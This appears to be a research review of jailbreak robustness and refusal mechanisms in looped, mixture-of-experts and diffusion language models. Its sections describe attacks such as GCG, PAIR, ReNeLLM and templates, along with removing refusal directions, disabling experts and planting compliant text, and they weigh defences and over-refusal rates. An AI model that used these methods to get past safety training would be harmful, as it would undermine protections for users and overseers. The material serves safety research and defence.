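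| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts at four loops, before and after removal | Refusal gap at one loop, before and after addition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ouro-1.4B | 95% → 13% | −10 → −5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 98% → 75% | −17 → +22 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 95% → 89% | +35 → +37 |

Removing the direction had a large effect on the base model and a modest one on the others. Adding it restored selective refusal only in the 1.4B Thinking model. In the other two, it increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts. Adding a random direction of the same length moved the Thinking model's gap from −17 to −5, so perhaps a third of the improvement had nothing to do with refusal. The direction clearly contributes to refusal in Ouro, but the evidence that it is the main thing missing at one loop comes from only one model.

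### Jailbreaks can work better with more loops

The prompts so far were mostly plain requests. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) attacked the two Ouro base models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts through repeated selection. For each of four benchmarks of harmful requests, they made separate versions of each attack for the model running one, two, three and four loops. This gave 48 sets of attack prompts per model. They tried every set at all four loop counts, for 192 settings per model. The table shows average attack success rates.

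| Loops | 1.4B: plain requests | 1.4B: jailbreaks | 2.6B: plain requests | 2.6B: jailbreaks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.9% | 29.9% | 41.1% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 48.9% | 21.7% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 61.8% | 29.6% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 61.1% | 28.3% | 71.5% |

Jailbreak success on the 1.4B model doubled when the number of loops rose from one to four. Success on plain requests fell unevenly in the larger model and ended about where it began in the smaller one.

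Attacks also transferred between depths. On the 1.4B model, GCG prompts succeeded 74.1% of the time at the depth they were made for and 54.6% at other depths. Transferred prompts occasionally did better. After preference training, for example, the 2.6B model running three loops was slightly more vulnerable to prompts made for two loops (66.2%) than to those made for three (63.2%). When an attacker could try the prompts from all four depths, at least one GCG prompt worked on 90% of requests to the original 1.4B model. Part of that increase occurs because the attacker has four tries instead of one.

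More loops can help a model refuse plain harmful requests and also make it easier to jailbreak. The extra loops may make the model better at refusing requests it has recognised as harmful, which is enough to stop a plain request. They may also make it better at following complicated text, including a jailbreak, and at writing a useful answer once the jailbreak has worked.

The one-loop results may also make the model look more robust than it is, because Wang and colleagues didn't filter out broken text and told their judge not to count vague answers as harmful. In the other study, 41% of the 1.4B base model's answers to harmful prompts at one loop were too repetitive to keep. The averages could also mislead, because three quarters of the prompts tried at each depth were made for a different depth. The refusal direction at one loop is unlike the direction at later loops, so prompts made for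 later loops may work poorly at one loop.

Azizi and colleagues found the opposite pattern with fixed jailbreak templates that were not tailored to Ouro. At four loops, a role-play template raised the 2.6B Thinking model's harmful compliance from 8.0% to 71.7%. At one loop, compliance was 44.7% without the template and 83.0% with it. On the 1.4B base model, which both studies tested, another template also worked better at some loop count below four (35.4%) than at four (14.6%). The most likely reasons for the disagreement are differences in the type of attack and in how the studies treated broken text, but nobody has tested them separately.

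### Can the operator fix it at run time?

Ouro has a built-in gate that can stop the loops early when more computation seems unnecessary. The gate might protect the model if it gave harmful prompts more loops. But in the 1.4B Thinking model, at the setting that stops earliest, harmful prompts got almost the same number of loops as harmless ones (an average of 2.44 versus 2.40).

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the gate doesn't help, but their figures suggest that it helped one model. On the 1.4B base model, the refusal gap was 71.2 points at full depth and 70.3 points with the gate, which used 46% of the computation. A fixed limit with the same average computation would have given a gap of about 47 points. The gate had little or no advantage in the two Thinking models. A stopping point that varies may therefore be safer than a fixed limit in some cases, even if the gate doesn't respond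 to harm.

They also tried giving all harmful prompts one depth and all harmless prompts another, using the correct labels. This did little better than using a single depth for everything. Choosing the best depth for each prompt after seeing the results would have raised the gap to 89.6 points, but no operator could do that. Picking the best of four outcomes would also widen the gap even if the differences between depths were random.

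### Training at random depths

A more promising remedy is to train the model to refuse at every depth. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, along with 1,200 ordinary examples. One version learned only from the output of the last loop, as is standard, while the other learned from the output of a loop picked at random for each example.

Both versions almost stopped giving harmful help, even at one loop, where compliance fell from 27.0% to below 1%. The standard version did this by refusing nearly everything, including 86.5% of harmless prompts. The random-depth version refused 58.5% of harmless prompts, which is still far too many for a useful assistant, but its refusal gap was 39.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the standard version. Over three training runs, the gap averaged 43.0 points for the random-depth version and 6.6 for the standard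 version, so the advantage wasn't due to one lucky run.

At two loops, a more realistic setting, the choice of training method mattered less. Standard training cut harmful compliance from 23.6% to 1.2%, but the model refused 44.9% of harmless prompts. With random-depth training, harmful compliance was also 1.2%, and the model refused 27.5% of harmless prompts. The original model's weakness may therefore be largely due to limited safety training. Zhu and colleagues list maths, code, science and conversation data for fine-tuning the Thinking models, but no dedicated safety set.

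Azizi and colleagues report that training at random depths does not reduce accuracy at full depth. Their main run matched the original model's 78.3% on maths, but the average over the three runs was 75.0%. The test had only 120 problems, so a small loss of accuracy is possible but unproven.

The results on Huginn are more mixed. Azizi and colleagues first had to train it to refuse, since the released model complied with 45.5% of the harmful prompts. After standard training, compliance was 3.1% at 32 loops, 4.0% at eight and 19.4% at four, so pretraining at random depths evidently hadn't made the later safety training work at every depth. Training refusal at random depths kept compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth tested. But from four loops upwards, the refusal gap was smaller than with standard training (37.9 points against 45.3 at four loops), so some of the extra safety came from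 refusing more harmless requests.

The random-depth version of Ouro-1.4B was also more vulnerable to jailbreak templates than the version with standard training. With the role-play template, its highest compliance at any depth was 23.3%, compared with 15.5% for the standard version and 72.1% for the original model.

### SafeBridge

Wang and colleagues found that jailbreak success still varied widely with the number of loops after ordinary preference training (DPO). On the 1.4B model, jailbreaks succeeded 2.7% of the time at two loops and 35.4% at four. The lower rate is less impressive because at two loops the model also refused 63.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 1.6% at four.

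Applying DPO to all four loops at once didn't help. This is surprising because training on a randomly chosen loop, which also weights every loop equally on average, did help in the other study. The training data may be part of the reason. Azizi and colleagues taught refusals directly, whereas only 15% of Wang and colleagues' preference pairs compared a safe answer with an unsafe one. In 44% of the pairs, both answers were unsafe. But removing those pairs made little difference, so this can't be the whole explanation.

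Their own method, SafeBridge, makes three changes:

- Loops two to four each get a small set of extra weights that rescale and shift the output of every layer. These add about 0.02% to the size of the model.
- A connection carries the state after the second loop directly to later loops, because the model tended to be safer there.
- The training makes safe answers more likely and unsafe ones less likely at each of these loops. It gives extra weight to the weakest loop and penalises any loss of safety from one loop to the next.

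Across all 192 settings, the average attack success rate on the 1.4B model was 4.56% with SafeBridge, 21.06% with DPO and 50.44% with no extra training. On the 2.6B model, the rates were 9.85%, 44.93% and 65.66%. When Wang and colleagues removed SafeBridge's parts one at a time, results worsened most without the term that labels each answer safe or unsafe. That term has little to do with looping, but the extra weights for each loop also mattered a great deal.

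Over-refusal also increased somewhat. At four loops, the 1.4B model refused 14.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 4.4% after DPO. At two loops, it still refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

A bigger reservation is that Wang and colleagues used the same 48 sets of attack prompts on every version of a model. They apparently made the prompts for the original Ouro models, so nobody adapted an attack to SafeBridge. The 4.56% shows that old jailbreaks stop working, but an attacker who targeted the new model would probably do better.

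### Larger looped models

The models in these safety tests all have only 1.4 to 3.5 billion parameters, but looping has already spread to much larger models. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) describes a way to add loops to existing models and applies it to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes a 750-billion-parameter looped model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in November. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also looped.

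The two sizes of Ouro don't clearly show how model size affects safety. The larger Thinking model kept far more of its refusal behaviour than the smaller one when run with fewer loops, but the larger base model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one at every loop count.

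## Where does refusal sit in a mixture-of-experts model?

Mixture-of-experts models probably don't have a set of experts dedicated to refusal. Disabling a handful of experts can lower a model's refusal rate by about 20 percentage points, but routers choose experts mainly by a request's topic, and part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts. There is very little evidence on whether the mixture-of-experts design makes a model easier to jailbreak with an ordinary prompt.

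### How the router picks experts

The MLPs in a mixture-of-experts layer are called experts, and the router scores all of them for each token. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, describe the computation in two steps:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\Psi x), \qquad y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual stream, $\Psi$ is the router's weight matrix, $p_e$ is the probability the router assigns to expert $e$, and $\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$ is that expert's output. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs, $y$, to the residual stream.

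Suppose a layer has four experts, the router gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2, so only the first two experts run. If a given entry in the output is 4 for the first expert and −2 for the second, the layer adds 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × (−2) = 1.4. Some models rescale the chosen weights so that they sum to 1. The weights then become 0.625 and 0.375, and the layer adds 1.75.

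Designers use this arrangement because it gives a model many more parameters without a matching increase in computation. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight of the 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters.

Earlier research found that the router tends to send text in particular languages or subject areas to particular experts. If training also concentrated refusal in a few experts, a jailbreak might succeed by changing the wording of a request enough for the router to skip those experts.

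### The case for safety experts

*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that control refusal by counting how often each expert was active on harmful requests, on jailbreak versions of the same requests, and on harmless prompts. These counts depend on the choice of prompts, so the method kept only experts that ranked near the top in repeated samples. It treated experts that were prominent for plain harmful requests but not for jailbreaks as the ones that control refusal. Disabling them had a large effect on how the model responded to plain harmful requests.

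| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

These falls are large for so few experts, but there was no comparison with disabling randomly chosen ones. The closest thing to a control is a run on Qwen3 that skipped the repeated sampling and disabled 15 experts. Refusals fell by only 7 points in that run, so the choice of experts does seem to matter. All four models still refused most of the requests.

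How often a model uses an expert is also a poor guide to the expert's influence. Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, recorded the routing of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in five models. In each model, four to seven of the ten experts used most for harmful prompts were also among the ten used most for harmless prompts. Harmful prompts used a slightly narrower range of experts in most of the models. In OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they spread over the equivalent of about 39 equally used experts per layer, compared with about 41 for harmless prompts. Even this small difference may overstate the effect of harmfulness, because the two sets came from different collections and presumably differed in topic and style.

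When Siddiky and colleagues disabled the OLMoE experts that were disproportionately active on harmful prompts, the model refused more often. When they instead disabled 21 experts chosen by a measure of influence, refusals fell from 34 to 9 out of 100 harmful prompts, and the answers did not become incoherent. Refusal can therefore depend heavily on a small group of experts, though counting how often experts are active may not identify them.

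### Routing follows the topic

If refusals had their own route through the network, the router should select different experts when a model refuses than when it complies. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Its tests included measuring the divergence between two sets of routing weights, which is 0 when they are identical, and counting how many of the eight most heavily used experts in each layer were the same. The table's refusal and compliance figures are for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

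| Comparison | Divergence | Shared experts, out of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal and compliance, same harmful prompt | 0.014 | 7.18 |
| Refusals of two different harmful prompts | 0.349 | 6.71 |
| Coding task with and without an instruction to refuse | 0.010 | 7.04 |
| Coding and translation tasks, both with that instruction | 0.338 | 2.93 |
| Harmful prompt and a harmless rewrite on the same topic | 0.101 | – |
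| Two random harmful prompts | 0.236 | – |

In each case, changing the topic or the prompt altered the routing more than changing the behaviour or the intent did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router sends a request to the experts that handle its topic, and that refusal arises from what those experts compute.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing refusal and compliance on the same prompt. The researchers fed the model each answer in turn and recorded how the answer's tokens were routed. The two answers used different words but shared most of their main experts. In GPT-OSS-20B, they shared 7.92 out of eight, compared with 5.34 for refusals of different prompts. The coding test is weaker evidence because the task's wording was the same with and without the instruction, so similar routing is to be expected. For the test of intent, the researchers listed only seven pairs of prompts,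 such as one about stealing an identity and one about getting a legal identity. The routing divergence within these pairs was also more than 40% of that between random prompts, so harmful intent, or the few words that express it, may have some effect on routing.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An expert could process all text about chemistry and also contribute to refusing requests for chemical weapons. Disabling it would then reduce refusals, even though the model uses it just as much when it complies. The routing measurements are evidence against a separate path that only refusals take. They also weaken the idea that jailbreaks work by steering requests away from safety experts. A jailbreak changes the wording and often the apparent topic, so the routing would change whether or not that change made the attack work.

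### Why designs may differ

Marbut and colleagues compared three open models using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For each expert, they calculated how much more often the router ranked it first on one set than on the other. They then summarised how widely these differences were spread with entropy. For shares $q_e$ that add up to 1, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_e q_e \log q_e$$

It is 0 if one expert accounts for the whole difference and rises as more experts share it. With base-2 logarithms, two equal shares give an entropy of 1 and four equal shares give 2. These are the results without a system prompt:

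| Model | Experts run per token | Entropy, top-ranked expert only | Entropy, all chosen experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

When only the top-ranked expert was counted, the differences in Mixtral were spread over three to six times as many experts as in GPT-OSS, depending on the base of the logarithm. Marbut and colleagues suggest that each expert has to handle many tasks in a model with a few large experts, but can specialise in a model with many small ones.

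Much of the apparent specialisation disappears when the analysis includes all the chosen experts, not only the top-ranked one. In GPT-OSS, the top-ranked expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so ignoring the other three is misleading. With the longer of the two system prompts tested, OLMoE's entropy over all chosen experts was 3.15, the same as Mixtral's. GPT-OSS remained more concentrated.

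Specialised routing has no obvious link to stronger or weaker refusal. Without a system prompt, GPT-OSS complied with 10% of harmful requests, Mixtral with 46% and OLMoE with 64%. GPT-OSS and OLMoE, the two models with more specialised experts, therefore had the lowest and highest compliance rates. The three models also differ in developer, size and training, so comparing them can't show much about the effect of the number of experts.

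The same study looked for the refusal direction in the output of individual experts. When the researchers could choose an expert from any layer, interventions based on that one expert had on average 78% of the effect of an intervention on the whole layer's output. The figure was 54% when the expert had to come from the layer where the whole-layer intervention worked best. Experts that stood out in the routing counts were better choices than random ones only in GPT-OSS.

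The remaining effect presumably comes from information that attention and earlier layers have put in the residual stream. A system prompt asking for safe behaviour made the experts in that fixed layer matter less, especially in Mixtral. Refusals that follow instructions in the context may therefore depend more on attention, while refusals learned in training may depend more on the experts. However, Marbut and colleagues didn't test attention separately.

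### Running fewer experts

An operator can reduce $k$ to make a model faster, much as they can run a looped model with fewer loops. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models using a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, usually keeping about two thirds of the chosen experts.

Harmful compliance rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points in OLMoE and by 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3-30B-A3B, became slightly safer. Qwen1.5-MoE's overall compliance with plain harmful requests didn't change, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed the increase.

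Whether a model rescales the weights seems to explain much of the difference between models. In the example with four experts, dropping the second one lowers the total weight from 0.80 to 0.50 unless the model rescales what is left. All five models without rescaling became significantly more compliant at some reduced number of experts. Of the four with rescaling, only Qwen3 did, and only with two of its eight experts left, by which point its accuracy had collapsed.

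Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested the loss of weight and the loss of experts separately. Reducing the weight alone made all three affected models more compliant. Removing the experts but restoring the lost weight increased compliance only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two models, compliance therefore rose mainly because the experts as a group contributed less, rather than because particular safety experts were missing.

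Most of the harm occurred while the model read the prompt and began its answer. SafeStart runs the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the smaller number. This kept compliance within 1.3 points of the original level in the three affected models and preserved at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at moderate batch sizes. SafeStart can fail when a jailbreak delays the model's decision about whether to refuse. With a template that dictates the opening words of the answer, compliance in Ling-lite was 12.5 points above the original level.

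### Safety training that takes routing into account

Training can change the experts, the router or both. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary safety training often teaches the router to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse and leaves other experts largely uncorrected.

The RASA method alternates between two steps. It first finds the experts, about 10% to 15% per layer, that successful jailbreaks activate more than plain versions of the same requests do. It trains only those experts to refuse, keeping the router fixed. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route the jailbreak much like the plain request.

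To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE in both ways, then made each trained model process jailbreak prompts with OLMoE's original routing. After ordinary training of all the weights, the share of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%, depending on the attack. After RASA, it fell only from 100% to 94–96%. Ordinary training relied on changes in routing, but it must have improved the experts too, since the untrained model's share was only 10–47%. The test somewhat favours RASA, because ordinary training had changed the routing at least five times as much, so restoring the original routing disrupted that model more.

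A further experiment is less convincing evidence that RASA found the right experts, because it shows where the new training put refusal rather than where refusal was before. Returning the selected experts to their original weights cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to randomly chosen experts cut them only to 92%. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so restoring most of the random ones undid little or no training.

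After training on three types of jailbreak, OLMoE responded harmlessly to 98–100% of new requests that used these jailbreaks, and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 100%, up from 4–9%. For Qwen3, each of the three training rounds took about nine minutes on four H100 processors, once the method had found the experts. The training preserved general abilities.

Over-refusal in Qwen3 rose substantially, from 5% to 24%, although ordinary training of all the weights raised it to at least 50%. Protection also transferred poorly when training covered only one type of attack. Qwen3 trained only on persuasion prompts still gave harmful responses to every prompt from FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text. A version of OLMoE trained specifically on conversations still failed about half the time against a system of several models that adapts its attack over a conversation. The largest model tested has 47 billion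 parameters, far fewer than the leading mixture-of-experts models.

### Are mixture-of-experts models easier to jailbreak?

The closest comparison is between two Qwen3 models of similar total size. According to *SAFEx*, jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 points, from 93.6% to 45.2%, and that of the dense Qwen3-32B by 27.8 points, from 92.6% to 64.8%.

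*SAFEx* attributes this gap to the architecture, but the models aren't matched closely enough to support that. The dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token, and there is no evidence that the two had the same safety training. Other results point the other way. On SafeRBench's plain harmful requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the safest Qwen3 model with thinking on, although the 235B mixture-of-experts model did much worse. Among diffusion models, *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model refused 99% of direct harmful requests, compared with 60% to 80% for three dense models, but these models weren't matched either.

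Models with nearly the same expert layout can also differ greatly in how often a jailbreak succeeds. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight both have 26 mixture-of-experts layers. For each token, each layer runs six of its 64 experts, plus two more that process every token. In tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, with no experts removed, the jailbreak succeeded 43.6% of the time on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 86.9% on Moonlight.

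A fair test would train a dense and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data, give them the same safety training, and attack each with prompts adapted to it. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Without one, showing that a model's safety behaviour breaks when its weights are edited doesn't establish that it is vulnerable to prompts. Disabling experts requires access to the model's internals, and Arditi and colleagues used such access to remove most refusals from dense models too.

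An attacker limited to writing prompts can change the routing only indirectly, and it is unclear how much that helps. Liang and colleagues built an attack that uses the model's weights to find text that avoids the experts RASA had retrained. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, but a ready-made jailbreak that ignores routing worked on that model about 90% of the time.

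## Do diffusion language models resist jailbreaks better?

Diffusion language models resist some jailbreaks developed for ordinary models, but lose much of this advantage once someone adapts the attack. They revise an answer over many steps, which gives them many chances to replace a harmful beginning with a refusal. This is the usual argument for their robustness, but the revisions can also remove refusals.

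### Filling in a whole answer

Nearly all the safety studies concern masked diffusion models, which start with a fixed number of blank positions for the answer, often 128. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank, using the prompt and the tokens already in place. It keeps some of the predictions, typically the most confident ones, and leaves the rest blank for the next step. If someone asks for the capital of France, the model might place "Paris" first and fill in the words before it later.

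Attention in a diffusion language model runs in both directions, so a word near the end of the answer can influence one near the beginning. In a left-to-right model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, and the opening words strongly constrain the rest. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this constraint in two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions that each came with a harmful answer and a refusal. For both kinds of response, the models gave the actual next token a much higher probability after the first few tokens. A model therefore tends to continue as it started, whether it was complying or refusing.

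A diffusion model could partly avoid this, because it doesn't have to settle the opening words first. But as Yamabe and Sakuma explain in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (2025), typical implementations never blank out a filled position again, so the model can't take back a token it has placed. Only its predictions for the remaining blanks can change from step to step.

The most studied model is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch. LLaDA-1.5 is a version with extra preference training. Dream, with 7 billion parameters, started from the weights of a left-to-right model. Gemini Diffusion is a closed model from Google DeepMind.

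### An old attack on a new kind of model

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, attacked LLaDA-1.5 with GCG, which uses a model's weights to optimise odd-looking text. The attack succeeded on 16% of the requests in JailbreakBench. For Llama-3-8B, an ordinary transformer, they cite a rate of about 50%. They also found that compliant fragments often appeared in the early intermediate steps and were then replaced by a refusal.

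This comparison is much weaker than it looks. The 50% comes from another study, which may have used different attack settings. The two models are about the same size, but they differ in developer, data and safety training. He et al. also made LLaDA-1.5 write from left to right in this test, because GCG is designed for models that write in that order. The low rate therefore can't be due to the model's ability to write in any order.

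GCG also did little better than no attack. When He and colleagues sent the same kind of requests without it, 10% succeeded against LLaDA-1.5, so GCG added only about six successes per 100 requests. The model may have corrected itself in nearly every case, or GCG may never have found text suited to the model.

### The correction argument in symbols

He and colleagues favour correction, and they give a mathematical argument for it. Let $D_t$ be the chance that the answer is in an unsafe state when $t$ steps remain. They assume that each step shrinks this chance by some factor $a_t$ below 1:

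$$D_{t-1} \le a_t\, D_t$$

If an attack brings the chance to $d$ with $T$ steps left, the final chance is at most

$$D_0 \le d \times a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_T$$

If $d$ is 0.8, every factor is 0.95 and 50 steps remain, the attack's final chance of success is at most $0.8 \times 0.95^{50}$, or about 0.06, so an attack that looked likely to succeed would nearly always fail.

The mathematics is correct, but the bound depends entirely on the assumed factor. With 0.99 instead of 0.95, the bound is 0.48. Even if every factor is below 1, the product need not shrink towards zero, because the factors could approach 1 as the answer fills up. If they were 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, their product would never fall below 0.89, however many steps the model took.

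To check the assumption, He and colleagues sampled answers at each step and measured the share that contained none of 28 words and phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This share fell as the model proceeded. But a harmful answer that calls something illegal counts as safe on this measure, as does any answer containing "Hello!", which is also on the list. A vague answer with none of the phrases counts as unsafe. For PAIR attacks on LLaDA, the keyword method gave a success rate of 66%, while GPT-4o judged 18% of the attacks successful.

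The measure could also fall without any correction. Early predictions are often fragments, so they may lack a refusal phrase only because the model hasn't formed a sentence yet. He et al. report a steady fall on LLaDA for all four attacks they tracked, including ReNeLLM, which still succeeded 63% of the time.

They explain why some attacks succeed by estimating each factor as the ratio between consecutive steps and multiplying the ratios together. For successful attacks, the product stays close to 1. But everything between the first and last steps cancels:

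$$\frac{D_{T-1}}{D_T} \times \frac{D_{T-2}}{D_{T-1}} \times \cdots \times \frac{D_0}{D_1} = \frac{D_0}{D_T}$$

A product near 1 therefore means only that the answer ended up about as unsafe as it began, which describes a successful attack without explaining why it worked.

### Revision works in both directions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested correction more directly in *Beyond Token Positions*. They fixed a short compliant phrase somewhere in the blank answer before the first step and let the model fill in the rest. If later steps reliably corrected a harmful beginning, the phrase should have had little effect. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from StrongREJECT.

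| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---:|---:|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of the answer | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| One eighth of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| One quarter | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters | 29.7% | 5.1% |

Both models usually failed to recover from a compliant opening, a weakness they share with left-to-right models. LLaDA was vulnerable even to a compliant phrase near the end, which shows that the order in which a model places text matters as well as the text's position. Dream recovered well from compliant phrases in the second half. A refusal phrase at the start had the opposite effect, cutting unsafe answers from LLaDA's base model from 86% to 8%.

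The researchers then looked at unsafe answers that arose without any such interference. In 98% of LLaDA's, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions, but the model went on to place such a word in only 4% of them. The refusal signal lasted about 7 steps on average in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones. So the model often predicts a refusal and then drops it, the opposite of the correction that He and colleagues describe. They studied an attack that mostly failed, so one would expect them to see compliant text turn into refusals.

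Wang and colleagues also found that making the models place a single refusal word as soon as they predicted it helped in the first few steps but made little difference after 16 to 32 steps. This is hard to reconcile with a correction that continues at a similar rate throughout. The finding suggests a simple remedy of placing a refusal word early if the model predicts it three steps in a row. On HarmBench, this lowered LLaDA's unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% and Dream's from 10.0% to 5.3%. Accuracy on maths problems barely changed, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether the models refused more harmless requests.

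How well a model recovers seems to depend heavily on training. Safety training normally starts from a blank answer, so the model gets no practice in recovering from a bad start. Yamabe and Sakuma gave LLaDA that practice by starting it from partly harmful answers and rewarding it for finishing safely. Before this training, LLaDA finished harmfully 88.7% of the time when they replaced its predictions with a harmful answer at step 16 of 128. Afterwards, the rate was 8.3%. The same reinforcement learning from blank answers lowered it only to 76.7%. All three versions have the same architecture, so it allows recovery but doesn't guarantee it.

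The order in which the model fills the blanks, a run-time setting, also matters. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared six orders on four diffusion models, keeping each model's weights the same. On plain harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time with every order. The researchers then placed misleading text around the blank answer, which someone running an open model can do. With short text on both sides, the average rate of harmful answers on one set of 50 requests was 90% for left-to-right filling and 63% for random order. With text only after the answer, right-to-left filling was the worst, at 54%, compared with 40% for left-to-right.

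The most dangerous generation order therefore depends on where the planted text is. Random order looks safest when there is text on both sides of the answer, but Mo and colleagues attribute this to the poorer writing it produces. Left-to-right models don't share the risk from text planted after the answer, since they can't use what comes later. Even a safety warning placed there raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 36%.

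### Requests inside a larger context

Most attacks that work by changing the answer need control over how the model generates text, which customers of a closed service don't usually have. But ordinary prompts can work too. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a larger structured context. He and colleagues found that the full attack succeeded on 63% of requests to LLaDA, compared with 9% for rewriting alone. For LLaDA-1.5, the rates were 64% and 10%.

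Placing the request in a structured context without rewriting it worked even better, succeeding 86% of the time on LLaDA and 87% on LLaDA-1.5. This may be because the context makes the harmful content look like part of a legitimate task at every step, leaving no isolated compliant phrase for the model to replace. He et al. offer a similar explanation for Gemini Diffusion, which tended to prioritize completing the outer task.

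Gemini Diffusion had no public programming interface, so it was tested by hand with ten prompts, five of which produced unsafe output. The model therefore isn't immune, but with so few prompts the true attack success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Dream held up much better, with an attack success rate of 33%. It also had the lowest rates of the three open models under the other ordinary-prompt attacks. This counts against the idea that diffusion itself provides the protection, because Dream is the one that began as a left-to-right model. Its lower rates could come from its inherited weights, its safety training or a weaker ability to follow the outer task.

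### Basins and barriers

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (September 2026) gives a more general account. It describes safe and harmful answers as two basins in a landscape, separated by a barrier. Safety training makes the path from a harmful request lead into the safe basin. A jailbreak must either disguise the request so that the path starts near the barrier, or push the answer across the barrier while the model is writing it.

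To find which side an answer is on, the researchers add up the probabilities that the model gives to refusal words, such as "sorry", and to compliance words, such as "sure". For one blank position, the energy gap is

$$\Delta E = \log \frac{P(\text{refusal words})}{P(\text{compliance words})}$$

A positive gap means the safe side, and the analysis adds the gaps over all the remaining blanks. A closely related ratio separated harmful requests from harmless ones before any token was in place, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. Recognition therefore comes very early in diffusion models, as it does in the looped and reasoning models. LLaDA also has something close to a single refusal direction, although Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that it doesn't transfer reliably to Llama-3-8B.

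When the researchers inserted part of a harmful answer at the first step, the gap partly recovered afterwards, but it didn't when they inserted it at step 8. This fits the other experiments better than a steady shrinking at every step would. The model can sometimes undo a very early insertion, but soon there is too much harmful text in place.

The early signal fails against attacks that plant text in the blank answer, because the planted text hides the model's first reaction. The researchers therefore added two measures of how the predictions change as the model writes. With all three combined, the AUROC was at least 0.83 for every attack they tested. The measures had to differ because the effect of the same attack was clearest across the whole vocabulary on LLaDA but in the refusal and compliance words on Dream.

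The landscape is a useful picture, but its "energy" is a ratio of word probabilities rather than a measure of harm. The English word lists work poorly on Chinese prompts, and detection on LLaDA weakens for answers longer than 128 tokens. The tests covered variations of known attacks but not attackers who try to avoid the detector. All the tested attacks interfere with the answer itself, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch a harmful request inside a structured prompt.

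### What a borrowed attack can show

A simpler explanation than correction for GCG's low success rate on LLaDA-1.5 is that GCG relies on a probability that is hard to calculate for a diffusion model. GCG looks for text that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. In a left-to-right model, the answer's probability is just the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling the blanks in an enormous number of orders, so the attacker has to estimate the probability from samples. The estimates are noisy and slow to compute, which makes them a poor guide for improving the text.

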